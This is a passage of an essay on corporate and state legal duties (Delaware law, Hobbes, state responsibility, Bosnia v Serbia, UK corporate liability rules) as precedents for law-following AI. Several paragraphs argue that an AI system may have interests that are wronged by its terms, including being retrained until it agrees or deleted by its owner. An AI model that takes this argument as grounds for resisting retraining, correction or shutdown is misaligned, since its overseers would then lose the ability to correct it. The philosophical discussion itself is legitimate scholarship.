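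Massey Energy's case was much closer to the factory example. In April 2010 an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over mine safety, and shareholders alleged that its managers had knowingly put coal production and profit ahead of the safety laws. When another company agreed to buy Massey in 2011, the shareholders asked a Delaware judge to stop the sale, partly because they would lose their claims against the directors. The judge refused, but wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and that directors cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit by breaking the law. Directors can lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

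Under this ruling, the factory's directors could not defend the dumping by pointing to the expected profit of 4 million. But the courts never decided whether Massey's directors had been disloyal. After the merger, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* because the shareholders had lost the right to bring them when they gave up their shares.

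Corporate law therefore rejects the price view, at least where directors know they are breaking the law. But it does not establish a political obligation. Delaware's rule is about what directors owe the company. The American Law Institute places an obligation on the company itself, but according to its commentary, the company owes that obligation to its shareholders, not to the state or other people. A company with a moral duty to obey the law would presumably owe it to the public, so a shareholder who was happy with the dumping could hardly release the factory from it.

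### From a useful rule to a moral duty

The public has good practical reasons to want companies to obey the law. In 2012, after American and British regulators fined the bank Barclays $453 million over attempts to manipulate a benchmark interest rate, an article in HuffPost argued that enforcement would cost far more if business leaders generally saw nothing wrong with profitable law-breaking. States would need more inspectors and more intrusive powers than democratic citizens would accept. This explains why everyone else should want the factory to obey, but it gives the factory little reason to treat its waste when nobody is looking.

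Philosophers have offered many theories of political obligation to explain why even human beings would have such a reason, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), none is widely accepted. Relatively few philosophers have asked about companies. *Cooperate, Comply, or Evade?* observes that management scholars typically assume businesspeople must obey the law, then ask what else businesspeople owe society.

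Some critics think it is hopeless to look for a corporate duty to obey the law, because companies cannot have moral duties at all. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary discussed in the HuffPost article, called companies "neither moral nor immoral". He held that when Yahoo helped the Chinese government suppress journalists' rights, it was only making money for shareholders and satisfying customers, as companies do. The article replies that executives do not lose their moral duties as individuals by taking a job. This is true, but it shows only that Yahoo's executives had duties. Whether Yahoo had any of its own depends on whether organisations can be moral agents, as Pettit argues and Velasquez denies. If they can, the obvious candidates for the source of a company's duty to obey are its consent, the benefits it receives and the state's role in creating it.

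### Consent through the charter

There is a stronger case that companies have consented to obey the law than that most citizens have. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century to the idea that people have agreed to obey their governments, and Hughes describes that idea as "controversial at best". But a company's founders choose to apply for a charter and accept its terms when they could have traded in their own names. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Theory*, the Canadian philosopher Wesley Cragg (2002) argues that corporations exist because of a partnership between shareholders and governments, who share an understanding, often unspoken, that corporations have an unconditional obligation to obey the law. Cragg thinks a company that obeys only when it is useful misunderstands what it is.

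One difficulty is that the founders consented before the company existed. Another is that relying on an unspoken understanding is risky, because a founder could say she understood the bargain as "obey or pay". The first problem seems manageable, because a company's officers continue to sign its annual filings and enforce its contracts in court, and they can propose to wind it up if they dislike the terms. Pettit's conversable company takes on other commitments in much the same way. The second problem is harder, though a founder who told the registrar that she planned to break any law whose fines were low enough would clearly not expect to get a charter.

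A founder's promise can bind a company because the founder, or a later officer, goes on to act as the company. Nobody acts as an AI system like this, including its developer's staff. A developer may promise a regulator that its system will obey the law, but that promise binds the developer, not the system.

The person who uses an AI agent is no better placed to consent for it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that under agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, an agent has to follow instructions only if they are lawful. An employee told to dump waste illegally may refuse, and is liable if he complies. But this rule assumes that the agent already has a duty to obey the law, so it does not explain how an AI agent would come to have one.

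One could also ask the system whether it agrees to obey the law. Many language models would readily say yes, but their developers trained them to give such answers and could have trained them to accept very different terms. If a bank could choose what its borrowers wanted as well as write their contracts, we would learn little from their signatures. A system's agreement would mean more if it sometimes refused and its developer did not respond by retraining it until it agreed.

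### Fair return for benefits

A second ground is that companies benefit from the legal order and so ought to do their part in it. The HuffPost article mentions defence, civil order, roads and schools as benefits. Companies also get benefits that individuals do not, such as limited liability, which means that owners lose at most what they invested. Philosophers call the general principle *fair play*, and Hughes illustrates it with a subway. The trains run because most passengers pay, so someone who jumps the turnstile takes advantage of everybody who bought a ticket.

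The fair-play argument for obeying the law is weaker when others are breaking it too. Hughes imagines a market for widgets in which customers care only about price. Suppose a widget sells for 100 euros and costs 97 to make, including 5 in tax. A firm that evades the tax can cut its price to 96 and still make 4 on each widget, while an honest firm that matches the price loses 1. The honest firms can sue, lobby for stricter enforcement or try to shame their rival, but if none of this works, they must evade the tax or close. Fair play does not settle whether they should evade the tax, which would be unfair to the firms that still pay, or pay it and be treated unfairly by the firm that doesn't.

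Hughes argues that a firm must nevertheless obey some laws even if it fails as a result, namely those that directly define who may use which money, land or other resources. The argument starts from Kant's principle that one should not act on reasoning that one could not consistently want others to adopt. Every business relies on the law to settle what belongs to it, so a firm that takes what the law assigns to someone else in order to survive cannot consistently want its rivals to reason the same way. Hughes accepts that fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking other kinds of law. This is probably the most careful answer to the price view, and it is narrower than the slogan that companies must always obey the law.

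It is hard to say what benefit an AI system receives. An agent that runs an online shop uses roads, courts and payment systems, but it uses them for its owner, who keeps the profit. If the agent has no interests, nothing can benefit it, so it owes nothing in return. If it has interests, the present arrangement looks like a poor bargain, because property law stops a stranger from wrecking its servers but allows its owner to delete it.

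The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose as an incentive could also support a moral duty. A system that kept what it earned, and could sue anyone who took it, would benefit from the legal order. Like Hughes's firms, it would also rely on the law to settle what belonged to it.

### Authority over what one has made

The third ground is that the state made the company and may therefore tell it what to do. This fits the concession theory of the corporation. But companies also have to obey states that did not create them. A Paris court, for example, fined the Spanish airline Swiftair over the crash in the Sahel. The argument also seems to justify too much, since a telephone company chartered by a dictatorship would have no moral duty to betray dissidents to the regime.

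A private developer usually builds an AI system, and a government at most permits it. The government gains some authority over the developer by granting the permission the developer asked for, but it is not obvious why the government should gain any over the system. If making something gives the maker authority over it, the system would owe obedience to its developer, which would support breaking the law whenever the developer ordered it.

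Making something probably doesn't give lasting authority over it. Parents have authority over young children, mainly for the children's own good, and lose most of it when the children grow up. A defender of the state's authority over companies can reply that a company, unlike a child, cannot be wronged. It has no interests before its founders register it, because it doesn't yet exist, and afterwards its interests seem to be only those of its owners, staff and customers. If a legislature chartered companies on the condition that they dissolve after ten years, investors might have a complaint, but it is hard to see how the companies themselves could.

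An AI system may have grounds to complain about its terms even though it did not exist before somebody trained it. A child had no interests before conception, and her parents still may not raise her as a servant just because she would not otherwise have existed. Whether something can be wronged by its terms depends on whether it has interests once it exists. Most people would say that a company does not, but whether AI systems do is disputed. If they have none, a legislature can set whatever terms are best for human beings, as it does for companies. If some of them do have interests, demanding complete obedience while giving them no rights might wrong them. A developer could try to avoid this problem by building a system that wants only to serve and obey, but parents who raised a child that way would still be open to the same objection.

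Other theories of political obligation do not depend on what an AI system agreed to, received or came from. Hughes discusses the philosopher Christopher Wellman, who compares obeying the law to rescuing someone. People would be in danger without law, and widespread obedience to just laws protects them, so anyone who can help without an unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so. Hughes objects that the sacrifice may be unreasonable for a firm that would go bankrupt. An AI agent would often have much less to lose by complying. If it can act on moral reasons, it might have a stronger duty of this kind than the widget firms do, especially if it files tax returns for a million people and could do more damage by cheating than any one of those people could.

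## States as holders of duties

Courts can fine a company that dumps its waste, seize its assets or dissolve it. No authority has similar power over a state. Other states can protest or retaliate, and an international court can judge a state only with its consent. States nevertheless owe each other duties, argue about them at length and usually fulfil them. They are therefore a useful precedent for an AI system that no court could easily punish, for example because copies of it were running in many countries.

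### Hobbes on actors and authors

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", built to protect natural men. Chapter 16 explains how the state can act. Hobbes traces the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, a mask worn on stage. An *actor* speaks or acts in someone else's name, and the *author* is whoever owns those words and actions, much as people own goods. Suppose a merchant sends an agent to buy a ship for up to 500 pounds. The merchant owes the money if the agent agrees to pay 450, but not if he agrees to pay 600, because the merchant never authorised that price. An agent who only pretended to act for a merchant has to pay for the ship himself.

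Hobbes thinks some things can have an actor, who represents them, without being able to be an author, who authorizes the actor. A rector can act for a church, a master for a hospital and an overseer for a bridge. Their authority has to come from the owners or governors of these things, so Hobbes thinks nobody could represent such things before there was a government. The heathen gods also held land through officers whom the state appointed, although Hobbes thought that an idol "is nothing". Guardians act for children and people who have lost their reason, who become authors of what a guardian did only if they later have the use of reason and judge that it was reasonable.

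An AI agent that books a hotel room is an actor, and its user is the author. It is harder to classify an AI system that is itself represented, for example by a lawyer in court. A delivery robot is clearly like the bridge. A more capable system could choose its lawyer, instruct her and object if she ignored its instructions, which looks more like what an adult client does. But Hobbes defines authority as a *right* to do something, and people can only pass on rights they have. I can authorise you to sell my house but not my neighbour's. A system with duties and no rights, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would have no right to pass on. Like the bridge, it could not authorise its lawyer, however well it reasoned, and her authority would have to come from the system's owner or the state.

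Hobbes also held that if an actor has promised to obey an author, and the author orders something that violates the law of nature, only the author breaks that law. This rule is troubling because an AI agent that dumped waste on its owner's orders could use it as an excuse, which modern agency law does not allow.

### Whether a state can act

Hobbes argues that a crowd becomes one person when each member consents to have the same man or assembly represent them. Pettit reads this as an early theory of group agency, but the political theorist Sean Fleming disagrees in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*. Hobbes sometimes uses "person" for the representative and sometimes for whoever is represented. Fleming argues that the state is a person only in the second sense. On his reading, the state is like a character in a play: it has no agency of its own and can act only through a representative.

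If Fleming is right, almost anything can have duties, as long as someone has the authority to act in its name. It would not need beliefs, goals or any understanding of the law. This makes the state an easy precedent to extend to AI, but the precedent gives little support to the view that AI systems should have duties because of what they can do. Officials fulfil a state's duties, and on this model a human representative would fulfil an AI system's.

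An AI system could also act without a representative, which no state can do. Hobbes calls someone whose words and actions count as his own a *natural* person. This description fits O'Keefe and colleagues' legal actor better than his description of the state does.

### How a state breaks a duty

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles set out when a state has broken a duty and what it must do next, but they do not list the duties, which come from treaties and custom. Under the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act if conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations.

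A *breach* is any failure to do what an obligation requires. The state need not have intended harm, unless the obligation mentions intention, and it need not have caused damage. A state that has promised to enact a certain law breaches its promise by not enacting it, even if nobody loses anything. Omissions count as much as actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. A state's own laws do not excuse a breach. Germany cited its neutrality orders to justify refusing the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, but the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that these orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles.

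*Attribution* is necessary because a state "cannot act of itself", as the commentary puts it. Some person or group has to do or omit something. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives several ways to attribute conduct to a state. The most common is through the state's *organs*, which include its parliament, courts, ministries and local police. What they do in their official capacity counts as the state's act even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. A state therefore cannot disown a border guard who fires on a foreign boat against instructions, unlike Hobbes's merchant, who could refuse to pay 600 pounds for the ship. Otherwise, a government could escape responsibility by issuing proper instructions that nobody followed.

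Private people's conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its *direction or control*, for example when hackers follow a ministry's orders. A state can also become responsible for someone's conduct by later adopting it as its own.

The commission says it chose the word "attribution" to avoid suggesting that the link is a fiction, or that the conduct is "really" somebody else's. It also calls the state "a real organized entity". Fleming would reject that description but could accept every article, because the articles work just as well if the state is a character that officials play.

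A state that commits a wrongful act must stop it and make full *reparation*. Reparation can take three forms: restoring the earlier situation, paying for the damage, and satisfaction, such as an apology or an admission of the breach. The state must also keep performing the original duty. Germany owed compensation for refusing the *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, and it still had to let later ships through. International law is therefore clearer than company law that paying a penalty does not buy the right to breach a duty.

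If the responsible state refuses to make amends, an injured state may take *countermeasures*, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards that state until it complies. The injured state must first demand compliance and, unless the matter is urgent, offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force or violate basic human rights. For example, if one country illegally closes its airports to another's airlines, the other might close its own airports in return. An AI system with no rights could not face countermeasures, because there would be no obligation towards it to suspend. Salib and Goldstein argue that duties need rights to support them, which is quite close to how countermeasures already work between states.

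### Bosnia's case against Serbia

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after capturing the town of Srebrenica. The killers belonged to the army of the Republika Srpska, a self-declared Serb republic inside Bosnia that no other state recognized. Serbia, then in a federation with Montenegro, had given this army money and military support and paid some of its officers. Bosnia sued under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) shows that a state can give an army this much support without the army's killings counting as the state's own act.

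The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent and punish genocide, but does not expressly forbid them to commit it. The International Court of Justice held that the convention implicitly forbids this, since it would be paradoxical to require states to prevent genocide but allow them to commit it. It also held that a state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual of it. Judges Shi and Koroma disagreed that the convention forbids states to commit genocide, partly because they thought it absurd for a state to promise to punish itself.

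The court found that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide. It then tried three ways of attributing them to Serbia:

- *Legal organs.* Neither the Republika Srpska nor its army was an organ of the Serbian state under that state's own law. Paying an officer's salary did not make him one.
- *Complete dependence.* A group can count as an organ in practice if it is merely the state's instrument. The court found that the Bosnian Serbs had some real autonomy.
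- *Effective control.* The state must have given instructions for, or had effective control over, the particular operation in which the crimes took place. General influence over the army was not enough. The evidence suggested that some members of the army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

The court therefore found that the genocide was not Serbia's act. It also rejected the charge of complicity, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when they supplied aid.

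But Serbia had broken its duty to *prevent* genocide. A state meets this duty by using all the means reasonably available to it, whether or not it succeeds. Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the convention. Its leaders must have known of a serious risk of genocide once the Bosnian Serb army decided to take Srebrenica, and they did nothing. Serbia had also broken its duty to punish genocide by failing to cooperate fully with the international tribunal seeking Ratko Mladić, the army's commander.

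Vice-President Al-Khasawneh thought the control test far too strict where a state and an armed group shared an ethnicity and a criminal purpose, and that overall control should have been enough. He also criticised the court for not pressing Serbia to hand over documents it had withheld. This second criticism is hard to answer, since the court found a lack of proof without seeing documents that might have supplied it. The choice of test is more difficult, because the strict test lets a state pay for an army and avoid responsibility for any crime it did not direct, while a looser one could hold a state responsible for crimes its leaders never knew about. The duty to prevent partly fills the gap left by the strict test.

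That duty is a good model for AI developers. A developer that ignored a serious risk that its agents would commit fraud could have broken a duty of its own, even if the fraud did not count as the developer's act. But the judgment also shows that a victim may get little from such a duty. The court awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre, because nobody could prove that it would not have happened if Serbia had tried to stop it. Bosnia received only a declaration that Serbia had broken its duty.

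The court's earlier orders had been no more effective. In 1993 it had told the government in Belgrade to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide, and the judgment found that Belgrade had disobeyed. Mladić was still free in 2007, and the court's judgment was not enough to make Serbia hand him over. Serbia arrested him in 2011 and sent him to The Hague, after the European Union had made progress towards membership depend on cooperation with the tribunal.

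### Crimes by "men, not by abstract entities"

At Nuremberg, leading Nazis argued that international law bound only states and could not punish the people who acted for them. The tribunal rejected this defence in 1946, declaring that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities" and that only punishing individuals could enforce that law. Officials therefore could not escape liability by saying they had acted for the state. The tribunal did not deny that states can do wrong, since the same judgment noted that international law "imposes duties and liabilities upon individuals as well as upon States".

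The tribunal also found the SS, the Gestapo, the SD and the leadership of the Nazi Party to be criminal organisations, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum records. These findings were meant to let other courts try people for having belonged to the organisations, so the punishment would still fall on individuals.

In 1976, the International Law Commission nevertheless tried to introduce crimes of state, with a draft that separated "international crimes" from ordinary wrongs. It had dropped the distinction by 2001, because no practice of punishing states had developed and courts did not make them pay punitive damages. The Commission quoted the Nuremberg sentence in its explanation. The final articles instead have a category for serious breaches of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide. All states must cooperate to end such a breach by lawful means, and none may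 recognise its results as lawful.

A state can therefore have a duty, break it and owe reparation without being a criminal. People often conflate duties with criminal liability when they discuss AI. A legislature could give AI systems duties without creating any crimes for them to commit, and the objection that one cannot jail a program would then be much weaker. But the Nuremberg tribunal could leave Germany unpunished because it was trying the men who had given the orders.

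### Duties that outlast their makers

Serbia's lawyers told the court that their country had cooperated with the tribunal since the change of regime in 2000. The court replied that Serbia was just as responsible for what the old regime had done. States also remain bound by their treaties and debts when governments change. If a treaty bound only the ministers who signed it, it would lapse with the next government, and if it bound only the citizens alive at the time, it would lapse as they died. Fleming argues that we need the idea of the state as a person to explain why neither happens.

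Holding states to their duties burdens people who had no part in the decisions that created them. Young Greeks have had to live with government debts run up before they could vote. Iraq did not finish paying more than 50 billion dollars in compensation for Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait until 2022, when most Iraqis were too young to remember the invasion. Fleming admits that, by the standards of ordinary morality, this looks like "a ghastly form of guilt-by-association". He defends it as politically legitimate under certain conditions, because authorised representatives acted in the state's name, but he does not claim that it is just.

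In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), the philosopher Avia Pasternak argues that citizens who willingly take part in their state share responsibility for repairing the harm it does, even if they opposed the policy. Her argument applies much better to most citizens of a democracy than to Iraqis under Saddam Hussein, whose participation was largely forced. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argued in 2016 that how a state divides the cost of a duty should depend on why it has the duty. If it owes reparation because a mining policy poisoned a river across the border, those who shaped the policy or profited from it should pay more.

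Collins's rule seems the fairest of these when the wrong is recent. It helps less with a debt from 1930, because everyone who caused it is dead. Pasternak is right that Saddam's victims had a strong claim not to pay, but if they had not paid, someone else, possibly the Kuwaitis, would have borne the loss. Fleming would have the creditor paid and openly accepts the unfairness.

Suppose an AI system agrees to run a town's water pumps for thirty years. After a year its developer replaces the model with a better one, and after five the developer goes bankrupt. If the duty belonged to the original model, it ended with the first upgrade. The town would do better to contract with a registered entity that had its own funds and could use one model after another. The duty would then outlast each model, as a state's duties outlast its governments, but the entity that owed it would be more or less a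 company.

Duties are harder to assign when the system that holds them can be copied. When Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006, Serbia accepted that it continued the old state and Montenegro did not claim to, so the judgment was addressed to Serbia alone. Two identical copies of an AI system would have equally good claims to be the one that signed the contract, and each might prefer that the other had signed it. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which duties each copy owed.

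An AI system also has no citizens, so no generation of young people would inherit its debts, which is the injustice that troubles Fleming. But lenders make thirty-year loans to states in large part because states can tax those young people. An AI system's creditors could collect only what it owned, unless someone else had guaranteed its debts. Hobbes called such a guarantor a surety.

### States as the first artificial agents

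*The Handover* (Runciman 2023) argues that the arrival of AI is the second time people have built powerful artificial agents. The first such agents were modern states and corporations, which began to spread in the seventeenth century and helped people become richer and live longer, but also brought colonial exploitation and world wars. Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, calls this transformation "the First Singularity", after the futurists' name for the moment when machines change human life beyond recognition. In his view, modern states are like machines because they keep working whoever staffs them and people can reproduce their design in places as different as Denmark and South Korea.

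Runciman thinks a state's power lies in what it can do, and that it is no smarter than the people in it. He does not claim that a state is literally an AI, and Hobbes never described his Leviathan as intelligent. Runciman and Fleming start from the same pages of Hobbes, but Runciman credits the state with "superagency" and Fleming gives it none. Runciman's emphasis is useful for learning to control AI even if Fleming is right about the metaphysics. An artificial agent can do enormous good or harm without having a conscience, and people have had centuries of practice in restraining such agents, partly by writing limits into their constitutions.

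Reviewers responded differently to David Runciman's *The Handover*. *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover* (2023), by the Irish politician, took the book as a reminder that states and corporations are not powerless in the face of AI. Merion West's *The Handover* read it as a plea for liberal democracies to discipline the people who control the technology. Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* was sardonic and treated Runciman's professorship as what rescued the book. Blake Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New* opened by suggesting that there may be only about a generation to set norms for AI. This suggests a serious objection to comparing AI with states. Restraining states took several centuries and many failures, including the wars that led to Nuremberg, and if Smith's estimate is roughly right, there will not be that much time to restrain AI.

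Runciman concedes another difference, that states and corporations have never entirely escaped "their human origins and make-up". Serbia could arrest Mladić only because police officers were willing to do it. A state cannot carry out an order if enough officials refuse it.

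## How a corporation's duties are carried out and enforced through people

A company depends on people as much as a state does. It can file a tax return or close a ferry's doors only if somebody does the work. When somebody fails to do it or does it badly, a court has to decide whether that person's conduct counts as the company's. International lawyers have one set of articles on this question for states, but courts and legislatures have given conflicting answers for companies, sometimes within the same country.

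### Whose conduct counts as the company's

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime, although its members could. Most American courts had given up this view by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The case concerned sugar shipped from New York to Detroit in 1904, when the published price was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the year. The railroad's traffic managers privately agreed to pay back 5 cents to keep the business of a Detroit dealer who might otherwise have shipped by water. A federal statute banned such rebates because they favoured some customers over others. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, with fines totalling 108,000 dollars for the railroad and 6,000 for the manager.

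The railroad argued that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised a crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The court replied that employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed in the course of their work, even against express orders, and that applying this principle to crimes went "only a step farther". It reasoned, largely on practical grounds, that penalties on individuals alone had failed to stop the rebates because the companies profited from them. Under this rule, which lawyers call *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), even a junior employee can make a company guilty by committing a crime on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit.

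Britain's House of Lords took a much narrower view in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969, a pensioner went into a Tesco shop in Northwich, England, to buy washing powder advertised in the window at 2 shillings and 11 pence, but found only packets priced at 3 shillings and 11 pence. An assistant had refilled the shelf with full-price packets the evening before and had not told the manager, who wrote "All special offers O.K." in his book without checking that shelf. The law excused a trader who had taken all reasonable precautions if the offence was the fault of "another person". Tesco had trained the manager and put three levels of supervisors between him and the board, so the case depended on whether he counted as "another person" or as Tesco itself.

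The Lords decided that he was. Lord Reid, one of the judges, reasoned that a company has no mind or hands and must act through living people, some of whom act *as* the company and not just for it. Such a person "is an embodiment of the company", and his guilt is the company's guilt. Lord Reid included the directors, perhaps some other senior officers, and anyone to whom the board had given full discretion over part of the business. He did not include a shop manager, who took orders from above.

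Six weeks later, according to Hansard (1971), a member of parliament complained that nobody had imagined a large firm could "escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister saw no need to change the law. Lord Reid had already answered a similar complaint by saying that prosecutors could charge the manager himself, just as they could charge a small shopkeeper, and that if Tesco had done all it could, punishing it could not make it do more.

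This seems right for a packet of washing powder, but much less convincing when the fault lies in how senior people have organised the business. The same need to find a "controlling mind" defeated the case against the ferry company after the Zeebrugge disaster. This requirement also favours large companies. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) notes that a small firm often has one or two directors who oversee everything, so prosecutors can easily find somebody whose guilt counts as the firm's. In a large company, the people who know what is happening are often too junior for their guilt to count as the company's.

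### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes added together what a corporation's employees separately know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above 10,000 dollars. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than 10,000 dollars. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work, so if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

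The jury convicted the bank, although McDonough and two former head tellers were not convicted. The bank objected that the judge had invited the jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability just because no single employee had brought that knowledge together.

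The case is weaker evidence for a corporate mind than it seems. According to one teller's testimony, a head teller knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". The jury may therefore not have needed to combine what different employees knew. The judge also did not let jurors combine employees' innocent intentions into a guilty one. They had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank as an organisation was flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

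The appeal court explained that a corporation's acts are "simply the acts of all of its employees" on the job. This is close to the aggregate theory of the corporation and at odds with List and Pettit's view of group belief. Adding up what employees know may be a fair way to assign guilt without describing what the organisation believes, as with the pilots' reports that Air France filed but never used. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) describes this doctrine as appearing only sporadically in the case law.

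### Corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court convict a company of any offence, even one punishable by imprisonment, and impose a fine instead of prison (University of Nottingham, *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*). Prosecutors can prove the company's fault by showing that its *corporate culture* (its attitudes, policies and practices) encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. One relevant factor is whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve, so a company can't defend itself just by producing a code of conduct that nobody follows.

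The law professor Eric Colvin reads these rules as allowing a court to find intention or knowledge in a company's culture when no individual had it. The Attorney-General's Department's official guide, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, instead requires that some human agent had the guilty state of mind. To explain why, it gives the example of a building company that neglects safety, whose crane driver kills a worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but if a bad safety culture could also supply an intention to kill, there would be no difference between corporate manslaughter and corporate murder.

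This is a good objection to Colvin's reading of the law, but a weaker one to the idea of corporate intention. A board that keeps a policy of bribing officials has a purpose that a merely careless board lacks, so intention and negligence can differ in how a company works. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a company can be negligent under Australian law when a court views the conduct of its staff as a whole, even if no single employee was.

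Australian prosecutors have rarely tested the Criminal Code's rules on corporate liability. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that federal prosecutors began only 13 cases against corporations under the Code between June 2009 and June 2019.

### The United Kingdom's newer offences

British law has moved away from Lord Reid's test in stages. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) traces the change from corporate manslaughter, through offences of failing to prevent certain economic crimes, to a general rule about senior managers.

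A *failure-to-prevent* offence makes a company guilty if an employee or other associate commits a particular crime for its benefit, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop such crimes. Parliament created one for bribery in 2010, and another has covered fraud in large organisations since September 2025. The company's offence is its own failure to prevent the crime, so a court does not have to treat the employee's state of mind as the company's. Serbia's duty to prevent genocide worked in much the same way.

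The *senior manager* rule goes back to Lord Reid's approach but covers far more people. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities. Parliament introduced the rule for economic crimes in 2023. According to Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026), no publicised case had used it by February 2026. Parliament then extended it to all offences in a statute that received royal assent on 29 April 2026 (CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*).

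The extended rule, section 250, came into force on 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the organisation commits it too. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a company can be guilty even when it was the victim of the manager's offence. A briefing published by Mondaq adds that Lord Reid's test can still be used as an alternative.

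### One false certificate under six rules

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees makes fire doors. A laboratory technician knows that one batch failed its fire test. A clerk in another building knows that this batch is going to a hospital, and prints a certificate stating that the doors passed, because the template includes that statement for every batch. Neither knows what the other knows. Assume that knowingly issuing a false safety certificate is a crime everywhere and counts as fraud.

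In another version of the case, a salesman learns about the failed test and sends the hospital the certificate anyway, to win the order for the company. In a third version, the head of the door division does this, and that person runs a third of the business but does not sit on the board. The verdict on the company under each rule would probably be as follows.

| Rule | Nobody knows both facts | The salesman knows both | The division head knows both |
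|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee's crime counts (US) | not guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Employees' knowledge adds up (US, occasionally) | guilty | guilty | guilty |
| Only top managers count (UK, 1971) | not guilty | not guilty | guilty only if the board gave her full discretion |
| Corporate culture (Australia) | not guilty, on the official reading | guilty if the culture tolerated false certificates or did not require honest ones | guilty unless the company exercised due diligence |
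| Senior managers count (UK, since June 2026) | not guilty | not guilty | guilty |
| Failure to prevent fraud (UK) | not guilty | guilty unless it had reasonable procedures | guilty unless it had reasonable procedures |

The hospital gets the same dangerous doors in every case. If no single employee knows both facts, the company is guilty of an offence that requires knowledge only under the rule that adds together what its employees know, although it might still be guilty of one that requires only negligence. If the salesman knows both, the company's guilt depends on the country and, under some rules, on how hard the company had tried to prevent fraud.

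Rules for attributing employees' conduct to a company vary between jurisdictions, and it would be odd if the company's mind varied with them. The rules are better explained as choices about whom to hold liable. They are good evidence that legislators can attribute almost any employee's conduct to a company, but weak evidence that the company itself is an agent. A legislature could just as easily attribute an AI system's acts to the company that runs it.

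None of the rules removes people altogether. The Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12* observes that for most offences a corporation can engage in conduct only through a human agent. Even the rule that adds up employees' knowledge applies only if those employees know something.

### Directors who must watch for law-breaking

Rules of attribution apply once something has gone wrong, but corporate law also has rules meant to make violations less likely. The best-known example comes from Caremark, an American health-care company that paid about 250 million dollars to settle claims arising from an investigation into whether it had paid doctors for referring patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that will alert them to violations of the law. A board that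 never arranged to be told about violations can't use its ignorance as a defense.

The standard is lenient. Allen thought that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make directors liable, and he approved a settlement under which Caremark's directors paid nothing. Such claims rarely succeed, but courts allow some to proceed. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the shareholders, the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety, which is about the most important risk an ice-cream maker has.

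Courts and regulators can also change who runs a company. An American court can bar someone who has broken certain securities laws from serving as a director or officer of a public company. As a last resort, a court can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, though judges are reluctant to do so. In 2022 a New York judge called dissolution an "extreme" remedy and refused to let the state's attorney general seek it against the National Rifle Association, whose executives were accused of misusing its money.

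### From law-following companies to law-following AI

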